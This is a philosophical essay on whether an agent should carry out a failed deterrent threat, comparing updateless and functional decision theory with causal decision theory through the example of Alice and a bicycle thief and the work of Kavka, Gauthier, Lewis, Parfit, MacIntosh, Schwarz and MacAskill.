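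To carry out this policy, Alice needs a random device that Bob can't predict. If he knew the result in advance, he would steal when she was going to let him off and usually hold back when she was going to punish him, and her average payoff would fall to −80. She must also act on the result. If she rolls a five-sided die after the theft and it comes up "punish", she faces the same choice as before, with the same 300 to lose. If she would roll again until she got the result she preferred, she would never punish, and Bob could work this out. So random punishment makes the problem rarer for Alice but doesn't remove it.

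Alice could get much the same effect with a milder punishment. If a beating a fifth as severe reduced each of their losses from it to a fifth, she could give it to every thief and again lose 16 on average. The beating would have to be slightly more severe than that for Bob to lose by stealing. In either case, the argument supports the response that deters Bob with the smallest loss to Alice, and that response may be much less than what she originally threatened.

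### Acting on the policy after the theft

According to premise 4, Alice should carry out the policy even though she would now be 300 better off if she didn't. Yudkowsky defended this view in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He accepted that an updateless agent may not do what is best in the branch of reality it ends up in, but wrote that it "denies that this was ever the principle of rational choice".

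He was arguing that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant. Suppose Alice has hired a guard who will beat up any thief the next morning, at the usual cost to her, unless she cancels the order. If she follows CDT, she will cancel it as soon as she hears about a theft. Bob can predict this, so she would do better to arrange beforehand not to hear about thefts until it is too late to cancel. An updateless Alice can safely listen to the news because she wouldn't cancel the order. This is an advantage for her, but perhaps a smaller objection to CDT than it seems, because game theorists have long accepted that information can hurt a player when the other players know she has it.

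A reply to Yudkowsky agreed that an updateless agent can let its later acts depend on what it learns. The agent will do this if its prior favours it, but not if, for example, other agents would exploit the dependence. Bob would exploit Alice in this way if he stole because he knew she would not carry out her threat once she learned it was too late to deter him.

Alice would lose her deterrent if she let thieves go because their thefts showed she couldn't have deterred them. When Bob steals from her despite knowing her policy, she can infer that he is determined, and punishing a determined thief brings her nothing even in the policy calculation. But any deterrable thief could give her the same evidence by stealing, so she would let everyone go, and the deterrable ones would steal too.

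She can make an exception only for evidence that a deterrable thief couldn't produce. For example, if every determined thief had a medical condition she could check for, she could let those thieves go and punish the rest. She would then lose 100 one time in ten, or 10 on average, and would never have to punish anyone.

### If Bob predicts perfectly

As Bob's predictions improve, ε falls. If he never misjudges Alice and never steals from anyone who would punish him, ε is zero. Alice then loses nothing by having a policy of punishing theft, because she never has to punish him, whereas she still loses 90 by letting theft go.

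The severity of the punishment also stops mattering as ε approaches zero. By the inequality, punishing is the better policy if *c* is below *L*(π − ε)/ε. This limit is 800 when ε is 0.1 and 8,900 when ε is 0.01, and it grows without bound as ε shrinks. If her neighbour were a perfect predictor, Alice could protect her bicycle by resolving to burn down her own house if he took it.

Now suppose she comes home and Bob has taken the bicycle. If he were a perfect predictor and she would really burn down the house, this couldn't have happened, so she must have been wrong about something. What she should do depends on how likely she had thought such a mistake was.

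Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar situation they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless the agent pays her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she predicts perfectly, an FDT agent would refuse to pay even after receiving the blackmail letter, so she never sends the agent one.

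Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, an agent who would refuse loses $900 on average. This is less than the $1,000 payment, so the agent refuses, even when holding a letter sent by mistake. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, so the agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would lose only $110.) The agent's choice depends on how likely a mistake was beforehand, so learning that the blackmailer has made one doesn't change it.

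Alice can reason in the same way. Suppose she had assigned probability δ to Bob being determined and 1 − δ to him being a perfect predictor who steals exactly when she would let him. The policy of punishing theft then has an expected value of −400δ, and the policy of letting it go has a value of −100, so she punishes if δ is less than a quarter. After the theft she knows that he is determined, but she had already allowed for that possibility when she ranked the policies.

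If δ was zero, she has a worse problem. An updateful agent who gave the theft zero probability can't update on it by the usual formula, which would require dividing by zero. An updateless agent never conditions on the theft, so she still decides to punish, but that decision depends entirely on a belief she can now see is false. If she could also prove that Bob wouldn't steal from her, she may be reasoning from a contradiction, and could then derive any conclusion about what would happen if she punished him. The natural remedy is never to be certain about what Bob will do.

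That doesn't help if the true explanation is one she never considered. Perhaps Bob took the bicycle while sleepwalking. Alice has to estimate what probability she would have given to sleepwalking if she had thought of it. If she lets the theft influence her estimate, she is updating after all. If she doesn't, she has to guess what a more imaginative version of her earlier self would have believed, and neither UDT nor FDT gives a method for this.

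This matters more when a threat would do more damage. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, readers raised Omega's demand from $100 to the murder of fifteen people, and then to the destruction of the observable universe. One objected that a person who seemed to hear such a request would more likely have gone insane than have met Omega. Another said this evaded the question and asked what a sane person should do.

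The objection seems more relevant to Alice. If she is standing outside her house with a can of petrol because a perfect predictor has taken her bicycle, she has probably made a mistake somewhere. But if she would always stop there, Bob can predict that too, and the threat won't protect the bicycle. It would be better for her to allow for mistakes when she chooses the punishment, by picking one she could bear at a realistic value of ε.

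Alice could see a theft even though Bob predicts perfectly if he predicts by simulating her in full detail, because the simulated Alice would also seem to see that he had stolen from her. Suppose Alice gives probability *s* to being the simulated one, and cares about what happens to the real one. By punishing, she would save the real Alice 100 if she is simulated and lose 300 if she is real. Even under CDT, she should punish if *s* is above three quarters, because in the simulation her response causes Bob to hold back. This argument is unlikely to apply to a human thief, who can judge Alice's character without simulating her in full detail.

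### When Alice should let the theft go

UDT and FDT therefore don't recommend carrying out every failed threat. Alice should let Bob go if her policy made no difference to whether he stole. For example, he might be a stranger who snatched her bag on a train, or he might have been starving when she had the only food. She should let him go even if she learns this only after the theft, as long as her evidence is something other than the theft itself and a deterrable thief couldn't have faked it.

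If Bob never learned of Alice's threat, whether she should carry it out depends on whether he would have expected retaliation anyway. Suppose she sent the threat in a letter, and it wouldn't otherwise have occurred to him that she might retaliate. If the post office returns the letter unopened, she should let the theft go, because his decision couldn't have depended on what she would do. His word that he never received it is much weaker evidence, since any thief could say the same. But if he knows her well enough to expect a beating without a letter, its loss doesn't change what she should do.

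Punishment may also cost too much. With π at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, Alice shouldn't carry out a punishment that costs her more than 800, even though Bob predicts her fairly well and she told him exactly what she would do. If she learns only after the theft that the cost has risen, she can let him go without weakening her policy for cases where punishment costs less, provided Bob could not have raised the cost himself.

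Alice's best policy depends on whether she can tell these cases apart. Suppose half the potential thieves are like Bob and half are strangers who would steal with probability 0.9 whatever her policy. If she can't tell them apart, she must treat them all alike, and the average value of ε is 0.5. Punishing everyone is then worth −200 and letting everyone go is worth −90, so she should let even Bob go. If she can tell them apart, she should punish the people who know her and let the strangers go, which is worth −65.

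### Where Bob differs from a coin

The comparison with counterfactual mugging is weaker in some places than the table suggests. A theft is evidence about Alice's own character, because Bob steals nine times as often from people who let a theft go as from people who punish it. If she had thought it equally likely that she would punish or let it go, then after the theft she should think there is only a 10% chance that she will punish. In counterfactual mugging, you learn nothing about your own character when the coin lands tails, because Omega then asks for the $100 whether or not you would pay.

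In this respect her situation is more like the transparent Newcomb problem. If she reasons like the FDT agent facing the full box, she compares a world where she punishes, and would probably still have her property, with one where she doesn't punish. This is harder to accept than even odds on a coin, because she has to reason as though the theft she has observed might not have happened.

Alice must also estimate π and ε herself, whereas Omega is perfectly honest and states the rules of its game, including the odds. She can't learn how often Bob would steal under each policy by watching him, because she has only one policy at a time. If her policy is to punish theft and Bob doesn't steal, she doesn't know whether she deterred him or he was honest all along. She may then overestimate π and later carry out a punishment even though the expected benefit of deterrence never justified the loss to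 her.

Most importantly, Bob, unlike a coin, gains if Alice believes he can't be deterred. If she thought he would steal with probability 0.9 whatever she did, she would value punishing him at −360 and letting him go at −90, so she would let him go. Bob would then have his 100. He therefore has a reason to look determined, and a better reason to become determined if Alice can tell whether he is pretending.

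Alice should discount what Bob says about his resolve. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that both sides want to signal resolve whatever their real policies are, so a rational agent should be moved only by signals that are hard to fake. But if Bob also chooses by policy, his resolve may be real. He may decide to steal no matter what he predicts Alice will do, expecting her to foresee this and conclude that punishing him would gain her nothing.

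## The earlier dispute about deterrent intentions

Philosophers were arguing about failed nuclear threats decades before Dai proposed UDT. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon traces the problem to a view that became influential among strategists in the 1950s, that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal, and hence irrational, but that threatening one still made sense. If the threat failed, a government whose country had just been destroyed would face the same choice as Alice after the theft, with far more at stake.

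### Kavka's paradox and the toxin puzzle

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a superpower that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its leaders are confident that the threat will work if they mean it, but they can't bluff, because leaks or spies would probably give them away. They also know that they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate after an attack, since retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians and the fallout might destroy the human race. But because they would very probably never have to retaliate, the expected harm is far smaller if they form the intention than if they don't.

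In a later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka reduced the main paradox to three claims that can't all be true:

- It would be wrong to retaliate after an attack.
- It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, since nothing else would reliably prevent the attack.
- If it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to form the intention to do it in those circumstances.

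Kavka gave up the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. He thought the principle seems obvious because most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, whether or not anyone acts on it, and if it works, nobody has to carry it out. Kavka called such effects on other people's behavior autonomous effects.

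But having a good reason to form an intention doesn't make it possible to form it. A rational and morally good leader can't simply resolve to retaliate while seeing conclusive reasons not to. Kavka concluded that the leader would have to corrupt himself first, for example through a re-education programme that left him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compared this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

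Replacing "wrong" with "irrational" throughout produces a parallel paradox, which is the version that concerns Alice. An act can be wrong without being irrational. For example, a government that cared nothing for foreigners might find it rational to take revenge on the country that attacked it, though doing so would still be immoral.

In 1983 Kavka added the toxin puzzle, which involves no threat and raises no moral question. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very sick for a day but do no lasting harm. You believe that the person making the offer can tell what you intend and will pay you tomorrow morning. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. Kavka thought that you would have an excellent reason to form the intention but that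 it would be irrational to drink.

### Three answers

Anthony Kenny answered that nobody should form the deterrent intention. By Kavka's account, Kenny argued that a leader who was certain the attack would never come couldn't really intend to retaliate. A leader who wasn't certain would be accepting a chance of doing something evil, which would make the intention wrong. Kavka replied that Kenny had given no reason for demanding certainty, apart from the principle in dispute, and that a small risk can be worth taking to prevent a much greater harm.

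James Sterba supported Kenny's side with the example of a gunman who threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The threat will probably work, so he will probably never have to shoot, but it is still wrong for him to intend to shoot if you refuse. Kavka pointed out that this gunman isn't preventing any injustice. He thought the intention would no longer be clearly wrong if you had stolen the money from the gunman and he needed it at once for an operation to save his child's life.

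In the version about rationality, Kenny's answer matches the standard view in game theory. On this view, Alice can't rationally intend to punish Bob, because she can see that punishing him would be irrational.

In 1984 David Gauthier defended the opposite view, that it can be rational both to form a deterrent intention and to carry it out. He compared the expected results of having the intention and of not having it, using an inequality like the one for Alice's policies. He argued that if having the intention has the better expected result, acting on it is rational too, even after deterrence has failed. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, calls this the Inheritance Principle, since the act inherits its rationality from the intention.

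Kavka found four arguments in Gauthier's paper and rejected them all. Gauthier claimed that if retaliating were irrational, rational agents couldn't form the intention to retaliate, which they needed for deterrence. Kavka answered that they could, by making themselves less than fully rational. Gauthier objected that the same agent would then count as both rational and irrational. Kavka thought this was coherent, because the agent would be rational when she set out to change herself and irrational afterwards. Gauthier also held that a rational agent assesses whole plans and not just single acts. Kavka agreed that this is often useful, but thought that a sensible planner changes her plan when the stakes are high and she learns something important, such as the fact that the attack has already happened.

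Gauthier's remaining argument was that agents would do better on average if they were retaliators. Kavka granted that they might, but denied that this makes retaliating rational. If a billionaire gave fortunes to everyone with some irrational trait, it might be rational to acquire the trait, but the trait would still be irrational. This resembles the reply, in defence of CDT, that Alice is merely unlucky. The comparison is inexact because the billionaire rewards one particular trait, whereas Bob cares only about what Alice would do to a thief, so any way of reasoning that led her to punish theft would deter him equally well.

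Kavka also considered the toxin puzzle conclusive against Gauthier, because it seemed obvious to him that nobody should drink the toxin after receiving the money. Gauthier thought drinking it was rational, so the puzzle is conclusive only for people who already share Kavka's judgement.

Kavka concluded that it is right to form the deterrent intention and wrong to carry it out. David Lewis agreed in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). Gauthier had argued that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied that his two judgements were about different acts, forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow. He admitted that forming the intention might cause the retaliation.

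Lewis gave much the same answer about people. A missile officer who sincerely intended useless retaliation would be protecting his country and would also be ready to massacre innocent people. Lewis called such a man a strange mixture of good and evil, and saw no need for a single verdict on him unless there is a last judgement.

In a footnote, Lewis raised a better argument for Gauthier's side. Nobody can acquire an intention just by saying "I shall". An intention seems to be made up of beliefs and desires about one's own future acts, so to give herself the intention to punish Bob, Alice would have to give herself a desire that would move her to do it. But if she had that desire, punishing him would satisfy it, and so would seem rational. Lewis replied that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy one desire that didn't fit with the rest and wouldn't serve her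 desires as a whole.

Lewis doubted that the paradox had anything to do with real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander-in-chief would know there had been many explosions, but not how much of his country was left or whether striking back could still protect it. He might rightly launch a counterattack in the hope that it would do some good, so he could deter an enemy without intending pointless revenge. Kavka was less confident that this would deter a reckless leader in the future. But if Lewis was right about what a commander could know, the history of nuclear deterrence is weak evidence about threats like Alice's, which she knows will do her no good to carry out.

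Derek Parfit took a view similar to Kavka's and Lewis's in *Reasons and Persons*, also published in 1984, and returned to it in the essay *Bombs and Coconuts*. In its example, a man and a woman share a desert island, and each can tell what the other is disposed to do. The woman has made herself a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out her threats even when doing so greatly harms her, and she has a bomb that would destroy the island. She uses it to make the man work for her, leaving him a life only just worth living. He then makes himself someone who ignores threats, and this frees him. Later she forgets that he has changed and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gives her a coconut, but he refuses and she blows them both up.

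Parfit thought it was rational for the man to acquire his disposition, but irrational for him to refuse the woman the coconut when he knew she would kill him. The same reasoning applies to the woman when she sets off the bomb. Her threat is much harder to defend than Alice's, because carrying it out kills her.

### Gauthier's change of mind

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew much of his defence of retaliation. He still thought it could be rational to do something disadvantageous because one had committed to it, but he now treated threats differently from assurances. An assurance is a declared intention to return a benefit, at some disadvantage to oneself, once the other party has provided it.

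His example of an assurance comes from Hume. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's a fortnight from now, and you would both do better harvesting together than alone. Your neighbour will help you first if she expects you to help her afterwards. But you are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, you don't care about her, and you are unlikely to see anyone from the area again. Once she has helped you, helping her would take work and bring you nothing. If you choose only by future consequences, you won't help her. She can foresee this, so you both harvest alone.

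You can't deceive her, because she is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor liar. You can't give her a sincere assurance either, if you expect to have sufficient reason to break it. Gauthier concluded that choosing only by future consequences defeats its own purpose, since it makes your life go worse than it could. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, counting the effects of both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible. You would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but you can't choose to do both, because to be sincere you must intend to keep it. The best course you can choose is to give the assurance and keep it.

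Gauthier added a test for commitments that you would do better to break. Keeping one is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Helping your neighbour passes this test because, although you would gain more by breaking your word, you still end up better off than if you had harvested alone.

Drinking the toxin also passes the test, since a million dollars and a day's sickness are better than neither. Gauthier argued that people should be willing to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if that were the only way to convince the donor. He said that deciding to drink it would be less trouble. Kavka could reply that, unlike the straps, a decision leaves you free not to drink when the time comes.

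Gauthier's example of a threat involves a lane that joins two farms to the public road. Your neighbour's farm lies beyond yours, and you have always maintained the shared part of the lane together. She now plans to stop, because she knows you need the lane and would maintain it alone. You threaten to let it go to ruin if she stops. Losing the lane would be worse for her than doing her share of the work, and worse for you than doing all of it.

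If she ignores the threat and you carry it out, you have no lane. If you had never made the threat, you would be maintaining the lane alone, which you prefer. So carrying out the threat fails the test, and it is also worse for you than backing down now.

Gauthier found that assurances often pass his test, while single threats normally fail it. This is because you have to act on an assurance only after it has worked and you have received something in return, whereas you have to act on a threat only after it has failed and brought you nothing. Since he thought rational agents can't intend to do what they expect to have insufficient reason to do, it seemed to follow that they can't sincerely threaten anyone.

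### The test applied to three cases

UDT and FDT agents reason about assurances and threats in the same way, whereas Gauthier's test would separate assurances from threats. Gauthier did not apply the test to counterfactual mugging, which Nesov proposed fifteen years later. The following comparison is therefore an inference from his argument, and it extends the test from commitments to dispositions that someone else predicts.

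| Case | If she does the costly act | If she had never been disposed to do it | Does she pass the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, after the rescue | Alive and $1,000 poorer | Dead in the desert | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | −$100 | $0 | No |
| Alice's threat, after the theft | −400 | −100 | No |

In Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver finds a man dying in the desert, and the man survives because he was willing to pay. Alice and the person who pays Omega after the coin lands tails have received nothing.

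Someone can therefore consistently pay the driver, refuse Omega and let Bob go. The test also supports taking only the full box in the transparent Newcomb problem. An agent who does so gets $1,000,000, and she would probably have found only $1,000 if she had been disposed to take both. But neither case commits her to carrying out a threat. Paying the driver would commit her to punishing Bob only if she also accepted that a benefit she might have received, but didn't, can justify a loss.

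Luck can make the hitchhiker's case more like Omega's. Suppose he learns in the city that a second car came by an hour later, and that its driver would have taken him for free. His willingness to pay has left him $1,000 worse off, so by the test he should refuse to pay. But if the first driver would have rescued only someone who would pay no matter what he later learned, the hitchhiker would have been glad, in the desert, to be that sort of person.

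### Failure as new knowledge

Gauthier gave an example to show that luck could make the test too strict even for assurances. If your neighbour doesn't help with your harvest, you get 5 and she gets 9. If she helps and you help her in return, she gets 10, while you get 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If she helps and you don't help her in return, you get 10 and she gets 0. You find out whether you have been lucky only after she has helped.

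If you give an unconditional assurance and keep it, you get (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 0) = 6.4 on average, which is better than 5. But if you are unlucky, keeping it leaves you with 0, so the assurance fails the test. The only assurance you could sincerely give is that you will help her if you are lucky. That is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to your neighbour, who would rather harvest alone and get 9. So she doesn't help you, and you get 5.

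In his earlier account, Gauthier solved this problem by letting the original deliberation settle the later choice. If it was rational to commit yourself given what you knew then, and you still think so, you carry out the commitment even though you have been unlucky. You could then give the unconditional assurance and expect 6.4. On the same account, Alice would punish Bob if her threat had been a good gamble.

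Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) calls a similar kind of agent resolute. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the outset and later follows it because it was the best plan, even where she would choose differently if she considered the remaining steps afresh. A more cautious chooser predicts her own later choices and adopts only a plan she will want to follow at every step, which is how Alice reasons under CDT. Resolute choice is close to UDT, but a resolute chooser must already have made a plan, whereas a UDT agent can work out after the theft what the best plan would have been.

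By 1994 Gauthier had rejected his earlier solution, because he thought that you learn something when a threat fails. You believed that making the threat was your best course, and now you know that it wasn't. This is true even if you had estimated the odds correctly, and even if you had expected the threat to fail but thought the possible gain worth the risk. Gauthier argued that if you carry out the threat anyway, you disregard what you have learned. When you have to keep an assurance, you usually haven't learned that giving it was a mistake, because your neighbour has done what you hoped she would.

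The argument seems weaker than Gauthier thought. Learning that a gamble lost doesn't show that taking it was a mistake. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, notes that someone who followed Gauthier's earlier theory would still carry out the threat, as long as she thought she had been right about the odds. To show that she is wrong, Gauthier has to assume that her reasons depend on how things have turned out, but an updateless agent rejects that assumption.

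### Threats as part of a general policy

Gauthier went on to argue that some threats can still pass the test, because a person may have a general policy of making and enforcing them. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating in a particular case may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the firm is still better off than if it had never had the policy, it is rational to retaliate.

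Suppose Alice has a policy of punishing thieves, which has already deterred four people who knew her character and saved her 400. Bob then steals from her, and punishing him would cost her 300 beyond the theft itself. Gauthier's test compares her life under the policy with her life without it, so the 400 counts even though she would keep it if she let Bob go. Punishing him still leaves her 100 better off than she would be without the policy, so by this test she should do it.

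On Gauthier's view, Alice should let Bob go if he is the only potential thief she ever meets. Gauthier counts only the benefits that Alice has gained, or may expect to gain, in her actual life. A UDT agent would still punish Bob if the odds had favoured a policy of punishing, because she also counts the theft that her policy would have prevented had Bob been easier to deter. Gauthier's view has the awkward result that two people with the same policy and the same odds may have to act differently because one has been luckier. A thief who knew that Alice's policy had never benefited her, and that she didn't expect it to, could safely steal from her.

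Gauthier's test also rules out what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person making them if she carried them out. Making such a threat might look like an excellent gamble if it was very unlikely to fail. But if it did fail, the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained her or was likely to gain her, so carrying it out would be irrational. Knowing this, she couldn't sincerely make the threat, and no policy she could rationally adopt would require it.

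These grounds would presumably rule out a suicidal nuclear counterattack. They would also presumably rule out Alice's resolve to burn down her own house if Bob stole her bicycle, which was the better policy under UDT if Bob was a good enough predictor. For Gauthier, Bob's accuracy makes no difference to what Alice should do once he has taken the bicycle. She has to consider whether the policy has benefited her by more than the house is worth to her.

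Gauthier admitted that this limit could leave someone unable to make a sincere apocalyptic threat, even when nothing else would save her from a serious misfortune. But under his earlier account, if such a threat failed, she would knowingly carry on towards disaster. He concluded that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that a person's choices will look best from every point in her life. He also suspected that threats may be worthwhile only against people who are not fully rational, because a rational target might have a policy of resisting them.

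### Changing one's preferences

MacIntosh argues that neither of Gauthier's theories would lead anyone to carry out a costly commitment. Under both, an agent should have whatever disposition or intention serves her best. Before an attack, that may be a disposition to retaliate, but after the attack it is a disposition not to. Mark Vorobej had raised this objection to the 1984 theory, and MacIntosh extended it to the assurances that Gauthier still defended in 1994. For example, if you assure your neighbour that you will return his help with the harvest, then once he has helped you, the intention that serves you best is to leave for Florida without helping him.

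It might help if the agent couldn't get rid of her disposition. MacIntosh compares dispositions of this kind to doomsday machines inside people's heads. But he doubts that someone with such a machine in her head chooses to retaliate after the attack. In his analogy, a man puts slow-acting poison in someone's soup and then repents, too late to save him. The man killed his victim freely, but he made that choice when he poisoned the soup, not after the victim drank it.

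UDT doesn't have this problem, because a failed threat doesn't change how the agent ranks policies. But she still has to explain why she should keep using her prior after learning more.

MacIntosh also argues that Gauthier's 1994 theory leads to contradictory advice. Suppose you could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. This would very probably make your life go better, so according to the theory you should do it, but it would also give you an intention that is irrational by the same theory. Lewis's reply to Gauthier seems to work here too. Arranging the brainwashing and retaliating are separate acts, so one can approve of the first and condemn the second. The charge is more serious for Gauthier himself, who held that an intention is rational only if the intended act is.

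MacIntosh proposes that an agent who needs to make a threat should change what she wants. Before the attack, she prefers as little harm as possible. She can serve this preference best by replacing it with a new one. She would still want as little harm as possible unless someone attacked her, but then she would want to retaliate more than anything else. Her enemy can see that she would now retaliate willingly, so he is less likely to attack. If he attacks anyway, she most wants to retaliate and has no reason to change her preferences back. MacIntosh thinks this answers the point in Lewis's footnote, because the agent revises her whole set of preferences rather than just adding a desire that conflicts with the others.

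The proposal has odd consequences. MacIntosh imagines someone who will give you a thing you badly want, but only if you first come to want very badly not to have it. On his view, you have a reason to change your preferences, even though you will no longer want the gift when it arrives. He replies that people often want things they won't be around to enjoy, such as their families inheriting their money.

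Alice could deter thieves in this way, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz later made a similar proposal about vengeful agents. But such a change doesn't show that carrying out a costly threat is rational. If Alice came to want revenge enough to make up for the 300, her threat would become a warning, and she should punish Bob under CDT too. If she hasn't changed by the time he steals, her existing preferences give her no reason to change then, because wanting revenge can no longer protect her property.

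## Objections from the moment of choice

Critics of UDT and FDT can accept that punishing theft was Alice's best policy before Bob stole from her, but they deny that this gives her a reason to punish him now. Most of their objections start from what she knows and can still change after the theft.

### What is no longer an option

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a victim whose secret would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain he will never face such a choice again. An FDT agent would refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to receive the demand. Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls this advice insane because the victim has already received the demand and can no longer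 avoid being blackmailed.

Alice is in the same position, although she made a threat instead of receiving one. She has already been robbed, so she can only choose between losing 100 and losing 400.

One reply is that an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who made enough mistakes, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail. When a reader raised this point, Schwarz agreed that it might be true, but his objection requires only one possible blackmailer who is accurate enough. The reply also does little to help Alice, because punishing theft can be her better policy even if Bob misjudges her one time in ten.

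In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill makes the objection with a more extreme case, called Bomb. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box costs nothing, but you can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict which box you would take, and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted "right".

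Under FDT you should take the left box, even though the bomb is in it. If your procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned it too, so you would almost certainly have found the box empty and saved $100.

MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any plausible theory should respect. Under this principle, if you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. In the pure case, Alice knows that Bob has stolen and that beating him would leave her worse off, so she should let him go.

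Defenders of FDT reply that the person who takes the bomb made an excellent bet and lost. Before the prediction, the odds were a trillion trillion to one that this policy would save $100, and losing a bet doesn't make it a mistake to have taken it. But a gambler who has lost usually has to give up her stake, whereas in Bomb you can still save your life, and Alice can still avoid losing another 300. Critics can agree that the bet was a good one and still ask why anyone should accept a loss that nobody is enforcing.

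The verdict in Bomb also depends on a prior that hardly anyone would have. Suppose you value your life at $1 trillion and initially thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor was a fraud who always plants a bomb. A policy of taking the left-hand box would then lose $1,000 on average to save about $100, so an updateless agent would take the right-hand box. Real agents should therefore seldom have to do anything as drastic as taking a box they know contains a bomb. This doesn't answer MacAskill's objection, because the agent in his case does have the extreme prior, and under FDT she should take the left-hand box and burn.

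### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one counts. Suppose many people are in Alice's position, and each faces one potential thief, who steals with probability 0.9 from people who let theft go and 0.1 from people who punish it.

| Whose results count | Punish theft | Let theft go |
|---|---|---|
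| Only people who have just been robbed | −400 | −100 |
| Everyone, over their whole lives | −40 | −90 |
| Alice, as she estimated beforehand | −40 | −90 |

Schwarz prefers to compare how agents do in each decision problem, however they came to face it. That comparison favours not carrying out the threat. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, and might do better over their lives in a world like ours, but he doesn't think this makes their choices rational.

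The lifetime score and the prior score agree here only because Alice's estimates are right. If thieves stole from punishers half the time, a lifetime of punishing would score −200 per thief, but she would still estimate −40. UDT and FDT rank policies by the prior, so an agent with a bad prior can follow either theory perfectly and still do worse than one who lets every thief go.

MacAskill adds that one can assess acts, characters or decision procedures, and that having the best of one does not guarantee having the best of another. A chess player wins by giving checkmate, but does better by following rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces than by thinking only about checkmate. Alice could likewise have the best character for deterring thieves and still act badly when she beats Bob up, much as Lewis separated forming an intention from acting on it. Defenders of FDT reply that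 a CDT agent who could choose her procedure for future problems would often drop CDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. This is an advantage in a procedure, especially for an agent that can modify itself, but someone who assesses acts and procedures separately can accept it without concluding that Alice should punish Bob.

FDT agents also seem to do worse over their lives in some problems. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents remained childless, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a CDT agent stays childless and happy. A reader objected that the two agents don't face the same payoffs, because only the FDT agent puts his own existence at risk by being disposed to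 stay childless. This difference explains why the FDT agent accepts the misery, but his father has already made his choice, just as Bob has already committed the theft.

Schwarz's other example starts from Newcomb's problem, which is like the transparent version except that the agent can't see inside the second box. The first box always contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if she expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. "One-boxers", such as FDT agents, take only the second box and usually get the million. "Two-boxers", such as CDT agents, take both and usually get $1,000.

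Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, then imagines Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has filled the second box only if she detected that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should now take both boxes, since leaving the $1,000 gains nothing. People who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other, so we can't say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world.

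The defenders reply that Newcomb's Revenge is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed an advantage for their theory only in problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. In Newcomb's Revenge, the outcome depends on what she would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks this difference doesn't matter, because in both Newcomb's Revenge and the original problem the demon gives a million dollars to people with a certain disposition. A defender of CDT could also call the original problem unfair, since the agent has no control over what is already in the box. This test of fairness seems natural only to someone who already thinks that the prediction depends on the choice.

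An updateless agent doesn't need such a test, because she can include both problems in her prior. If she expects Newcomb's Revenge with probability *q* and the original problem otherwise, and both predictors are perfect, being a one-boxer is worth 1,000,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*. Being a two-boxer is worth 1,000(1 − *q*) + 1,001,000*q*. One-boxing in the original problem is better if *q* is below a threshold slightly less than a half.

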